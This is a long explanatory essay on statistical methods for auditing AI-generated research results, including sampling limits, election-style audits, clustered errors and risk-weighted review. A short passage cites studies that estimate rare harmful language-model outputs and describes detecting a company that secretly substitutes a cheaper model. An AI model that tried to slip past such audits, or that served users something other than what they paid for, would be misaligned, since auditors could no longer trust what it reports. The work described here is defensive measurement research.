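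The rate of three new compounds in 34 targets can't be generalized to all the databases' predictions, because the team chose targets that it thought had a better chance of forming, that suited its furnace and that used elements it had on hand. Earlier groups that chose other targets got very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 from a less explored family.

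The 34 attempts are more useful for deciding which predictions to distrust. Eleven of the targets had a low probability of disorder, were stable according to one of the databases and were calculated to hold together when their atoms vibrate. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team proposed this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so the rule needs a test on new targets before anyone relies on it. Disagreement between databases is a simpler warning sign, and finding it requires no experiments. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable according to one and unstable according to another, so at least one database must be wrong about each of them. A computer could check every entry that the databases share for such contradictions.

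## What a random sample shows about the results nobody read

If the chemists had chosen their 34 target compounds at random from a complete list of predictions, the same laboratory work would have let them put a limit on the share of bad entries in that list. The calculation is short and is the same for crystals, proofs and cattle.

### The chance of meeting an error

Call the error rate p. One result drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. Two random results are both sound with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that n random readings include at least one wrong result is therefore

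1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the running example, where 5% of 10,000 results are wrong, a random draw of 200 has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of containing no wrong results. If just 0.5% were wrong, the draw would include at least one wrong result about 63% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many comprehension audits a laboratory would need.

A random sample can easily miss a handful of errors in a large batch. A random draw of 60 from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have had a 77% chance of including none of the three that the company withdrew.

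### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose readers draw 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random, study them and find no errors. If 10% of the manuscripts were wrong, a sample with no errors would occur about once in 550 tries. If 1% were wrong, it would occur more than half the time. The sample is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 10% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%.

By convention, statisticians put the upper limit at the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. To find it, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p the term ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the limit is

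p ≈ 3/n.

If people read a random 60 of the 722 manuscripts and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share that are wrong is 5%, or 36 manuscripts. If they read 300 of a million results and find nothing wrong, the limit is 1%, which still allows 10,000 wrong results. To lower that to 100, they would have to read 30,000 results and find nothing wrong. In the long run, a group that sets its limits this way will set them too low for at most one batch in twenty.

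Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations that had reported no blood-vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

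The limit is a worst case and a poor estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They combined the new agent's results with a prior centred on the old agent's risk and got an estimate of 0.022%, about 80 times lower than the limit. A hospital that used 1.8% as its estimate might well reject the safer agent.

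Winkler and colleagues also show that using a cautious limit for one number can make another misleading. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder, after a screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the rate of false alarms put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%. Their approach needs a relevant track record, though. A group probably has one by its tenth batch from the same model on the same kind of problem, but it may have nothing comparable for a new model. In that case, the limit is the safer figure to report.

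The rule also works for part of a batch, with n counting only the sampled results from that part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply it to subgroups such as age and gender. If only ten of the 60 manuscripts are in algebra, the exact limit for algebra is 26%, however clean the other 50 are.

### Why the size of the collection hardly matters

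The formula does not include the total number of results. Each random draw has the same chance of hitting a wrong result whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste. Before the survey, researchers calculated that they needed to test 29 of 5,000 animals to rule out an infection rate of 10%. For five million animals, the same calculation would require at most one more.

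The size of the collection starts to matter when people read a large part of it, because each sound result they set aside raises the proportion of wrong ones among the rest. If D of N results are wrong, the exact chance that a sample of n contains no wrong ones is (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) and so on, for n factors. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, an inspector has to swab 63 for a 95% chance of including an infected one. The formula for an unlimited supply gives 99.

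A simple correction is to multiply 3/n by 1 − n/(2N), which works well until people have read about half the collection. For a sample of 60 of the 722 manuscripts, it lowers the limit from 5% to 4.8%, and the exact calculation gives 4.6%, or 33 manuscripts. For a sample of 300 from a million results, the correction is negligible.

### Readers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that readers notice every error. If their detection rate is d, each random reading leads to a reported error with probability p × d, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ and the limit becomes 3/(nd). If readers notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles. After sixty manuscripts with no reported errors, the error rate could then be as high as about 10%, and after 300 such results from a million, as many as 20,000 could be wrong. The limit is only as reliable as the value of d, which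 has to come from experiments in which somebody knows where the errors are.

Checking more results can make up for a weak test. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, consider an AI company that secretly serves some customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and an auditor's test detects only 1% of the cheating in the requests it examines, about 3,000 random checks still give a 95% chance of catching the company. A service that handles billions of requests a day can easily accommodate that many. For a research group whose readers need a day for each proof, 3,000 checks would take 3,000 days of reading, so a test with a 1% detection rate would be pointless.

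More readings help only if readers miss errors by chance. If no reader would recognise a class of error, d is zero for that class, and a clean sample of any size is no evidence that such errors are absent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises anyone who sees a claim that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

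Most samples will contain some errors, and the same correction then applies to the estimate. If the readers in the running example report eight errors in 200 results and have a detection rate of 80%, the best estimate is 4% divided by 0.8, or 5%. The 95% range runs from roughly 2% to 10%, or 200 to 1,000 of the group's 10,000 results. Narrowing such a range takes a much larger sample. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates that a vet who expects about 15% of cattle to carry signs of brucellosis must test 545 to measure the rate to within three percentage points, whereas testing 19 would give a 95% chance of including at least one such animal.

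### What makes a sample valid

The limits hold only if the sample is drawn from a complete list of results, nobody can influence which results are drawn, and someone judges every result in the sample. The simple formulas also assume that every result has the same chance of selection, although weighting can correct for known differences. Vets make similar assumptions when they try to show that a region is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) warn in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that those assumptions usually fail in practice.

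The limit applies only to the set of results that was sampled. A random draw from OpenAI's 722 published manuscripts would give no limit for the attempts the company held back. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes small programs that turn existing mathematics problems into new ones and compute the answers. Experts solved 209 new versions of competition problems and found no errors, so the upper limit on the error rate for further problems from the same programs is 1.4%. It rises to 2.0% if the 149 groups of related problems count once each, since problems from one program can share a mistake. The system also writes harder problems that change the calculation itself, and the experts at first rejected about a quarter of those, more than 15 times the 1.4% limit.

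An author who knows which of her results readers will open can tidy those up first, and this is easy to overlook when nobody intends to cheat. The remedy is to freeze the list of results before drawing the sample, and to use a method that outsiders can repeat. Before a 2011 election audit in Merced County, California, the auditors posted the machine readings of all 7,120 ballots online. Four people then each supplied two digits, and a public program used the eight digits to choose which ballots to check.

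Readers are most likely to break the last condition, because some of the manuscripts they draw will be very hard. Suppose they set aside six of the 60 as too difficult and find the other 54 sound. They may want to report a limit of 3/54, or 5.6%, but that is right only if the six are no worse than the rest. If all six are wrong, the limit is about 19%. Replacing the six with easier papers leaves the same problem and makes it harder to see. If 72 of the 722 manuscripts are too hard for the readers and half of those are wrong, the batch could have an error rate of 5% even though the readers would find no errors in the other 650. Unless they can get help with the hard papers, the cautious choice is to count each skipped one as wrong.

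### How election audits decide when to stop

Risk-limiting audits meet these conditions in practice. Auditors check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to test whether the counting machines named the right winner. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators developed many of the methods. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of being corrected, whether a software bug or fraud caused it. The audit cannot replace a correct outcome with a wrong one, because only a full hand count can change the result.

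The auditors start by assuming that the reported winner lost, and they draw ballots until the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. Say the machines gave the winner 60% of the valid votes. In one version of the audit, a running score starts at 1. The auditors draw a ballot at random, multiply the score by 1.18 if it shows a vote for the winner or by 0.82 if it shows a vote for anyone else, and draw again. If the score passes 9.9, they accept the outcome and stop. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand. The audit would end after 14 ballots if all of them were for the winner, but it takes about 120 on average if the winner really has 60%.

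The rule works because in a tied race the score would be equally likely to go up or down by 18% at each draw, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most one chance in ten of reaching ten dollars, however long she plays. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot and stop as soon as it is high enough. Ordinary 95% limits don't allow this, because they assume the number of readings was fixed in advance. A group that uses them but keeps reading after an early error until the figures look acceptable will be misled more than one time in twenty.

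As with the rule of three, the total number of ballots hardly affects how many an audit needs to check. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he received 61.1% of the vote. For a winner with 52%, an audit would need to check 3,860 ballots on average.

Auditors need fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it. If they find no discrepancies, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. For a lead of 5%, that is 96 ballots, close to what the rule of three gives. Such a lead disappears if the machines counted 2.5% of all ballots for the winner when they were marked for the runner-up. At a risk of 10% instead of 5%, the 3 in the rule becomes 2.3, and 2.3/0.025 is 92 ballots. In Merced, where the lead was 2.7%,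 the auditors drew 198 ballots to leave room for a small discrepancy or two. All of them matched, and the audit ended.

A research group could borrow the method by releasing a batch only after the test had ruled out an error rate above, say, 5%. If the test failed, the group couldn't read all 10,000 results the way a county can count 7,120 ballots, so the obvious choice would be to hold back the whole batch. The group would also need to define an error clearly enough to avoid disputes like the one over A-Lab, just as auditors need rules for interpreting unclear ballots.

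### Why a rate is useful without a list of the errors

An error rate estimated from a random sample doesn't identify which unread results are wrong, and more random sampling won't change that. Someone about to rely on one theorem still can't tell whether it is among the wrong ones, so if the theorem matters enough, somebody has to read its proof.

A group has to make many decisions about the whole batch, such as whether to publish it, whether to treat one model as more reliable than another, and how much more checking to pay for. The error rate also gives the chance that an unread result is wrong when nothing else is known about it. A 1% chance may be fine for an idea that someone will test tomorrow anyway. It is much worse for a conclusion that depends on 20 unread results, because if each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong.

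Reading a random sample can also help people find errors in the results outside it. The sample is a fair test of any risk score or filter meant to pick out bad results, since it includes results that were marked as safe. Each error found in the sample also has a cause that may affect other results. When the experts rejected some of the harder problems in VeRA, Cheng and colleagues traced the faults to the code, the wording or the range of permitted inputs, and had the system fix them at the source. After these repairs and a second audit, the share of usable problems rose from 75% to 95%.

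## Errors that are rare and bunched together

Random reading is poor at finding rare errors, and the odds of finding one don't improve when the errors are all in one place. Suppose a group's agents produce 200,000 results, spread evenly over 100 subfields, and a faulty tool spoils 100 of the results, or 1 in 2,000. If all 100 are in the same subfield, 5% of the results there are wrong. Errors concentrated in one field, method or chain of dependent results are called clustered errors.

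Readers who study 500 results drawn at random from the whole batch have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 errors. That chance would be the same if the errors were spread across the batch. Reading five results from each subfield raises it only to 23%, because five readings in the bad subfield usually turn up no errors. But reading 59 results from that subfield alone would give a 95% chance of finding the fault.

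The gain comes from knowing where to look. A group that doesn't know which subfield contains the errors would have to read 59 results in each of the 100 subfields, or 5,900 in all, which is about what random reading needs for the same 95% chance of finding one. Even a rough idea helps a lot. If the group can name ten subfields that include the right one, reading 50 results in each gives it a 92% chance. Following a hunch also sacrifices little. A group that uses 60 of its 500 readings on a suspected subfield and draws the rest at random still has a 20% chance if the hunch is wrong.

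### How strongly machine errors bunch

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school arithmetic problems into templates, varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each, and gave them to three small language models. On a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of one model's failures came when the water term was 1, apparently because the model treated the 1 as one cup and converted it into teaspoons. On a juggling problem, 82% of another model's failures came when the fraction 2/7 appeared. These are the striking cases, and failures on some other problems were much more evenly spread.

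The researchers then had a program learn where failures were common and take most of its new tests from there, with a correction for the uneven selection. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform testing to estimate the failure rate equally well. But a computer could mark every answer, so thousands of trial runs took little effort. A group that needs a day to read each result has to learn where failures are common from a handful of errors.

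### Estimating what readers have not met

Suppose readers have studied 500 random results and found 20 errors. Eight of the errors belong to one class, three other classes have two errors each, and the remaining six errors are each the only one in their class. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next result will contain a new class of error is the number of classes seen exactly once divided by the number of results studied, which is 6/500, or 1.2%.

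This is because, if we remove one of the 500 readings at random, its class will be missing from the other 499 only if the reading is one of the six. That happens 6 times in 500, or 1.2% of the time. The 1.2% is also an estimate of the share of all results that belong to unseen classes. In a batch of 200,000, that is about 2,400 results, which might have one cause or hundreds.

The guarantee behind the estimate is weak for samples this small. After 500 readings, a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the estimate within 23 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. That is a worst case, and the error can be smaller in practice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It applied the method to fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software random inputs, and the estimates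 were reasonably accurate on six programs. However, fuzzers run far more tests than the number of proofs people can read.

If all 500 results are sound, there are no error classes to count and the formula gives zero, so the rule of three is the better tool. Software testers can avoid this problem by counting every kind of behaviour a program shows, including harmless ones. A bug would then be a new kind of behaviour, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the estimate becomes an upper limit on the chance of hitting a bug.

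The readings also have to be independent. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which every item appears at least twice in a row. With runs of two or three, the chance that the next item is new stays around 40%, but hardly anything appears exactly once, so the estimate of that chance falls towards zero. If an agent repeats each error in several neighbouring results, people who read its output in the order it was produced could wrongly conclude that they had seen nearly everything.

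### Two readers and the errors they share

Good–Turing concerns results that nobody has opened, while capture–recapture estimates how many errors remain in results people have already read. It compares the errors found by two readers who worked separately. The mathematician George Pólya suggested the calculation for proofreaders in the 1970s. If one reader finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of those errors were found by both, the total number of errors, including those both readers missed, is about *ab*/*c*.

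Suppose two readers check the same text and find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The second reader caught 18 of the first reader's 30, which suggests that she detects 60% of errors. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40. Together the readers have found 36 different errors, so about four remain. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that this estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the readers notice them independently. The method is also appealing because it gives a detection rate without anyone having to plant errors first.

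The formula underestimates the total when some errors are harder than others for every reader to see. Imagine 100 errors, of which 50 are easy and 50 hard, and two readers who each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50, and about 41 are on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 61. The readers have already found 59 between them, so they would expect two more, but 41 remain. This happens even though neither reader copied from the other, because both tend to miss the hard errors.

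Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that ignoring such differences can be extremely misleading. In one case that Tierney thought plausible, readers caught misprints 90% of the time on average, but the expected number remaining was 22 times the estimate.

Software engineers have tried the method on real documents. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions using inspections of requirements documents. The versions tended to underestimate the number of defects, and all were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more hopeful about pairs of inspectors in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*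 (1999). In their simulations, using a version that corrects for small samples led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

A group could sensibly use the estimate as a rough lower limit. If the estimate is high, many errors probably remain, but a low one is poor evidence that few are left. The limit would be especially weak for two AI reviewers that tend to miss the same errors. But the formula will overestimate the number of errors if one reader knows statistics and the other knows algebra, because their lists will hardly overlap.

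### Reading outwards from an error

When errors are clustered, readers are most likely to find more of them near one they have already found. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) turns this idea into a formal procedure. Readers first decide which results count as neighbours, such as those that used the same tool or dataset, and then read a random sample. Whenever they find a wrong result, they add its neighbours to the sample, and they repeat this with the added results until they find no new errors. Thompson compares this to tracing a sexually transmitted disease through the partners of infected people.

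Suppose the faulty tool produced all 2,000 results in its subfield, within the batch of 200,000. The procedure doesn't change the chance of finding a first error, which is still 22%. But once readers find one, they read the rest of the subfield, where one result in 20 is wrong, compared with one in 2,000 across the batch. They also read about 1,900 sound results. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005) calls these sound neighbours "edge units" and explains that they limit the method's usefulness. A narrower definition of neighbour, such as results from the same version of the tool, would avoid much of that reading if the group has kept the necessary records.

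The extra readings also distort the error rate. After a hit, the group will have read about 2,500 results and found 100 errors, or 4%, which is 80 times the true rate. One of Thompson's corrections divides the number of errors in a cluster by the chance that the random sample would hit it. Here the estimate is 100/0.22, or about 450 errors, if the sample hits the cluster, and zero if it misses. Over many repetitions the estimates average 100, the correct number, but no single estimate is close to it.

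In Thompson's example of a grid of 400 squares, where nine squares held all the objects and some held more than 80, the method was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as a random sample of the same expected size. On a less tightly clustered grid, with each square recorded only as empty or occupied, it did worse than random sampling until the initial sample reached about 50 squares, an eighth of the grid. Marking results right or wrong produces the same kind of record, so a group that reads 1% of its results should use the method to find errors but estimate its error rate from the initial random sample alone.

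### Letting a machine suggest the groups

Readers may not know which results are neighbours. Researchers who study image classifiers have a similar problem, and they use software to look for groups of inputs on which a model does unusually badly, which they call slice discovery. Typically, a program turns each item into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar numbers, then groups the items and compares the groups' error rates. A person then has to work out what the items in a high-error group have in common.

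A high error rate isn't enough to make a group useful. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random handful of misclassified images has a very high error rate, but nothing connects the images. *Domino* (2022) asks that each group correspond to a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) goes further and groups predictions that are wrong for the same reason, using the training examples that influenced them to judge this. Users must still infer which feature of those examples caused the errors.

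All of these methods need items whose correct answers are known, and researchers have those only for the results they have read. With so few, some groups can look bad by chance alone. If 5% of results are wrong everywhere and a program sorts 200 readings into 20 groups of ten, there is a better than 80% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20% or more. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a related problem. A program can find a cluster of failures that seems to match a concept, such as photographs taken at night, even though the model does well on night photographs overall. The remedy for both problems is to treat the pattern as unconfirmed and read new members of the group, chosen at random. For a subfield with a 5% error rate, that again means about 59 readings.

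### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers can estimate the rate of some language model failures without waiting for them to happen. A question that gets a safe answer once may have a small chance of getting a dangerous one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each of several hundred test questions, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the much larger number of questions that users will ask.

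Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then have a chance of about 2%.

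Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. Forecasts that used at most 1,000 questions to predict results for as many as 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The researchers did not test what happens when users start asking a different kind of question. This is a concern because Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

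Angell and colleagues also measured misbehavior with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly would take. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did something similar for failures that training had made rare, such as code that compares passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. They reversed the effect of the training until the failure became common, measured its rate, and used that to estimate the rate in the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct testing. With about 1,000 checked outputs, the method could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000.

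Before a research group can use these forecasts, somebody has to name the failure and a program has to be able to recognise it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often a rare event happens from exploring what such events look like, and the forecasts above do the estimating. They would help a group that already knows its agents sometimes invent a citation, but they would not have revealed the faulty tool. The methods that need less computation also require access to the model's internal workings or its full output probabilities, which customers of a commercial model may not have.

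### Errors that spread through dependent results

Results can also go wrong together because they rely on one another, as the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts showed. Suppose a batch of 10,000 results contains 100 basic ones, each supporting 99 others, and every result has a 1% chance of containing its own mistake. On average, one basic result is wrong, and it spoils the 99 that depend on it.

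If readers study the 100 basic results and catch 80% of the errors, and the group repairs those errors, they save about 80 results on average. If they study 100 results at random and check only the work in those results, they save fewer than two. So a group that knows which results the others cite has good reason to start with the most cited, even if it doesn't suspect errors in them. The list of citations has to be complete, though, and an AI agent may reuse an earlier result without citing it.

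This kind of reading leaves the other 9,900 results unread and misses the 99 or so mistakes that began in them. The graders of Kosmos judged its interpretations on the assumption that the underlying results were correct, and readers who do the same will pass a result that depends on a faulty one. If readers check the underlying results too, a random sample still gives a fair estimate of the error rate for a batch with such dependencies, but that rate is a poor guide to the next batch. By chance, more than a third of batches like this one would have no faulty underlying result, while others would have three or four, which would make several hundred results wrong.

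### The sweep after a first find

Finding one example of a shared fault is much more useful if a machine can then search every unread result for the same fault. A reader first works out the cause and turns it into a test that a machine can run, such as searching for a line of code, repeating a calculation or asking a language model a question. The group tries the test on some known examples of the fault and some sound results, then runs it on the whole batch and has people check the results it flags.

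In the running example, a search of the group's records is enough to find the results affected by the faulty data-cleaning script. For other faults, a language model has to read each result and decide whether the fault affected it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* describes a tool of this kind, which collects every example that fits a criterion stated in words.

When a fault is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged results are sound. Suppose a language model flags 90% of the results with the fault and 2% of the others. In the batch of 200,000, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad results and about 4,000 sound ones, so people would have to check more than 40 results for each real error. If the group knew that only one subfield used the faulty tool, it could run the model on just that subfield's 2,000 results and get the same 90 errors with 38 false alarms.

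A sweep can find faults that leave a trace in the record, such as a bad version of a program, a corrupted dataset, a citation of a withdrawn theorem, a wrong constant, or a claim that contradicts the saved output. Automated scans of journals already look for some of these traces. A sweep can also help with a misunderstanding once someone has identified it. After readers discovered that Aletheia had interpreted certain technical terms in a sense Erdős had not intended, a program could have listed every other problem that used those terms.

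Sweeping the records for a fault cannot work if they don't contain the evidence. If a technician swapped two samples before anyone entered the data, the files may look consistent, and only a new measurement would show the mistake. A group also cannot sweep for a fault that it can describe only as "the argument has a gap" or "this was the wrong method for the question". It can ask a language model to look for gaps, but the model would have to review every result afresh, would miss gaps as an ordinary reader does, and would hardly be helped by knowing about the first one.

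The group also needs to know how many cases the sweep missed. The simplest check is to hold back some of the errors that readers found by chance and see whether the sweep flags them. If it flags nine out of ten, its detection rate is probably near 90%, although ten examples leave a wide margin of error. With a fault as rare as 1 in 2,000, readers may have found only one example, and they will have used it to write the test. They can then read more results from the same tool until they find a few others to try the test on.

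## Weighting selection by risk and stakes

Knowing where errors are likely to be doesn't settle what to read, because some errors do far more harm than others. The case for risk-based selection combines the two in one formula:

value of reading a result = (chance that it is wrong) × (loss if it is wrong and nobody notices) × (detection rate) − (cost of reading it)

Suppose a group measures everything in hours of staff time, each reading takes four hours, and readers have a detection rate of 80%.

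| Result | Chance of being wrong | Loss if nobody notices | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart for an internal talk | 30% | 5 hours | −2.8 hours |
| Lemma that later proofs use | 5% | 400 hours | 12 hours |
| Dosing calculation | 1% | 10,000 hours | 76 hours |

A group that ranked these results by the chance of an error would read the chart first and the dosing calculation last. The formula reverses that order, and the chart isn't worth reading. The value of reading a result also depends on the detection rate. If readers would notice only 2% of the mistakes in the dosing calculation, reading it would be worth −2 hours, and the group should look for another way to check it.

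When reading time is short, the group should rank results by the hours saved per hour of reading. A proof that takes 40 hours to read and saves 200 hours on average is a worse choice than ten four-hour readings that save 30 hours each. The estimate of hours saved should also include related errors that finding one error would expose. If 300 analyses used the same faulty data-cleaning script, each may matter little, but finding the fault in one lets the group fix them all.

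Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and the loss is often the hardest to estimate. Rough guesses are good enough when the stakes differ by a factor of a thousand. When a group chooses among similar results, its ranking may reflect little more than its own guesses.

### Choosing which studies to replicate

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can repeat very few published studies. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines the replication value of a claim as the value of knowing whether it is true, multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, meaning the gain from removing all doubt.

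In their model, uncertainty is greatest when a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The value-of-reading formula instead gives the highest priority to results that are almost certainly wrong, because it assumes people will use a result unless a reader objects. But a group that is 95% sure a result is wrong can usually discard it without reading it.

A real replication removes only some of the doubt about a claim, so replication value overstates the gain from replicating it. Isager and colleagues argue that ranking claims by this value is still unbiased if the amount of doubt removed is unrelated to the claim's replication value. That condition could easily fail for machine-written proofs, since the most important ones may also be the hardest to check.

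They also report a review of 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained why the study was chosen. Of these, 52 mentioned the value of the topic, 51 uncertainty about the finding, 16 the researchers' own interests, and only four cost or feasibility. Some psychologists think personal interest is a good guide, as it is for original research, and others have proposed choosing at random.

*Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* (Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens, 2025) proposes an easily calculated score, roughly a paper's citations per year divided by the square root of the study's sample size. A study with 25 participants and ten citations a year scores 2, while one with 900 participants and 30 citations a year scores 1, so the smaller study ranks higher even though it is cited less often.

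Citations are a poor measure of stakes. They miss much of a study's influence on medicine and policy, and FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, part of a handbook on replication, points out that authors may cite a study as a negative example. Sample size is also a poor guide to uncertainty when the study is badly designed. Isager and colleagues would therefore use the score only to shortlist studies for people to examine in detail, and they want further tests before anyone relies on it. A new batch of machine-produced results has no citations yet, so the number of other results that depend on each one could replace the citation count.

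### Counting errors after an uneven selection

A group can favour risky results and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, as long as every result has a known selection probability above zero. For each error that readers find, the group divides one by that result's selection probability. It adds up these values and divides the sum by the total number of results, including those not selected. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson, who published it in 1952.

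A wrong result with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors if readers draw it and as zero if they don't, so on average it counts as one. A wrong result that readers could never have drawn always counts as zero, so the method fails for a group that reads only the results with the highest risk scores.

Suppose a risk score flags 500 of 10,000 results. Readers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged results, chosen at random, and find 20 errors among the flged results and one among the unflagged. Each flagged result had a 100 in 500 chance of selection, so each of the 20 errors counts as five, for a total of 100. Each unflagged result had a 100 in 9,500 chance, so the one error counts as 95. The estimate is therefore 195 errors, or about 2% of the batch. Dividing 21 by 200 without weighting would give 10.5%, or 1,050 errors.

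Nearly half of the estimated errors are among the unflagged results, and that part of the estimate rests on a single error that readers found. If they had found none there, the estimated total would have been 100, and if they had found two, it would have been 290. Even if 95 unflagged results are wrong, there is more than a one-in-three chance that readers would find none of them. The 95% range for the number of unflagged errors runs from about two to more than 500.

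The single find could also be a false alarm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for readers who sometimes reject sound work. In terms of errors, it subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported error rate, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If readers wrongly reject 1% of sound results, they should expect about one false alarm in 100 readings, and the corrected estimate for the unflagged results falls from 95 errors to zero. It would be worth having a second person check the find before the group reports a total.

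How the group divides its 200 readings affects how many errors it finds and how good its estimate is. The table assumes that 20% of flagged results and 1% of unflagged results are wrong, and that readers notice every error. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated total.

| Results read | Errors found, on average | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from the whole batch | 4 | 97 |
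| 35 flagged and 165 unflagged | 9 | 80 |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | 21 | 96 |
| 190 flagged and 10 unflagged | 38 | 299 |

The even split finds five times as many errors as a plain random sample and estimates the total just as well. Reading 35 flagged and 165 unflagged results gives the best estimate. This split is called Neyman allocation, and it makes each group's share of the readings proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the judgments within it. If people read only ten unflagged results, they would find no errors among them 90% of the time, and would then report about 100 errors in total instead of 195.

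### Machine judgments of everything, human judgments of a few

A filter's judgments can improve the estimate as well as guide the selection. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines machine judgments of a whole collection with human judgments of a small part of it. To estimate an error rate this way, a group calculates the rate from the machine judgments of the whole collection, then adds the average difference between the human and machine judgments (human minus machine) on the results that people read.

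Suppose a filter labels 600 of 10,000 results as wrong, or 6%. People read a random 200 of the results and find 10 errors, while the filter labelled 11 of those 200 as wrong. The filter overstates the error rate in this sample by one in 200, or half a percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 results is 5.5%.

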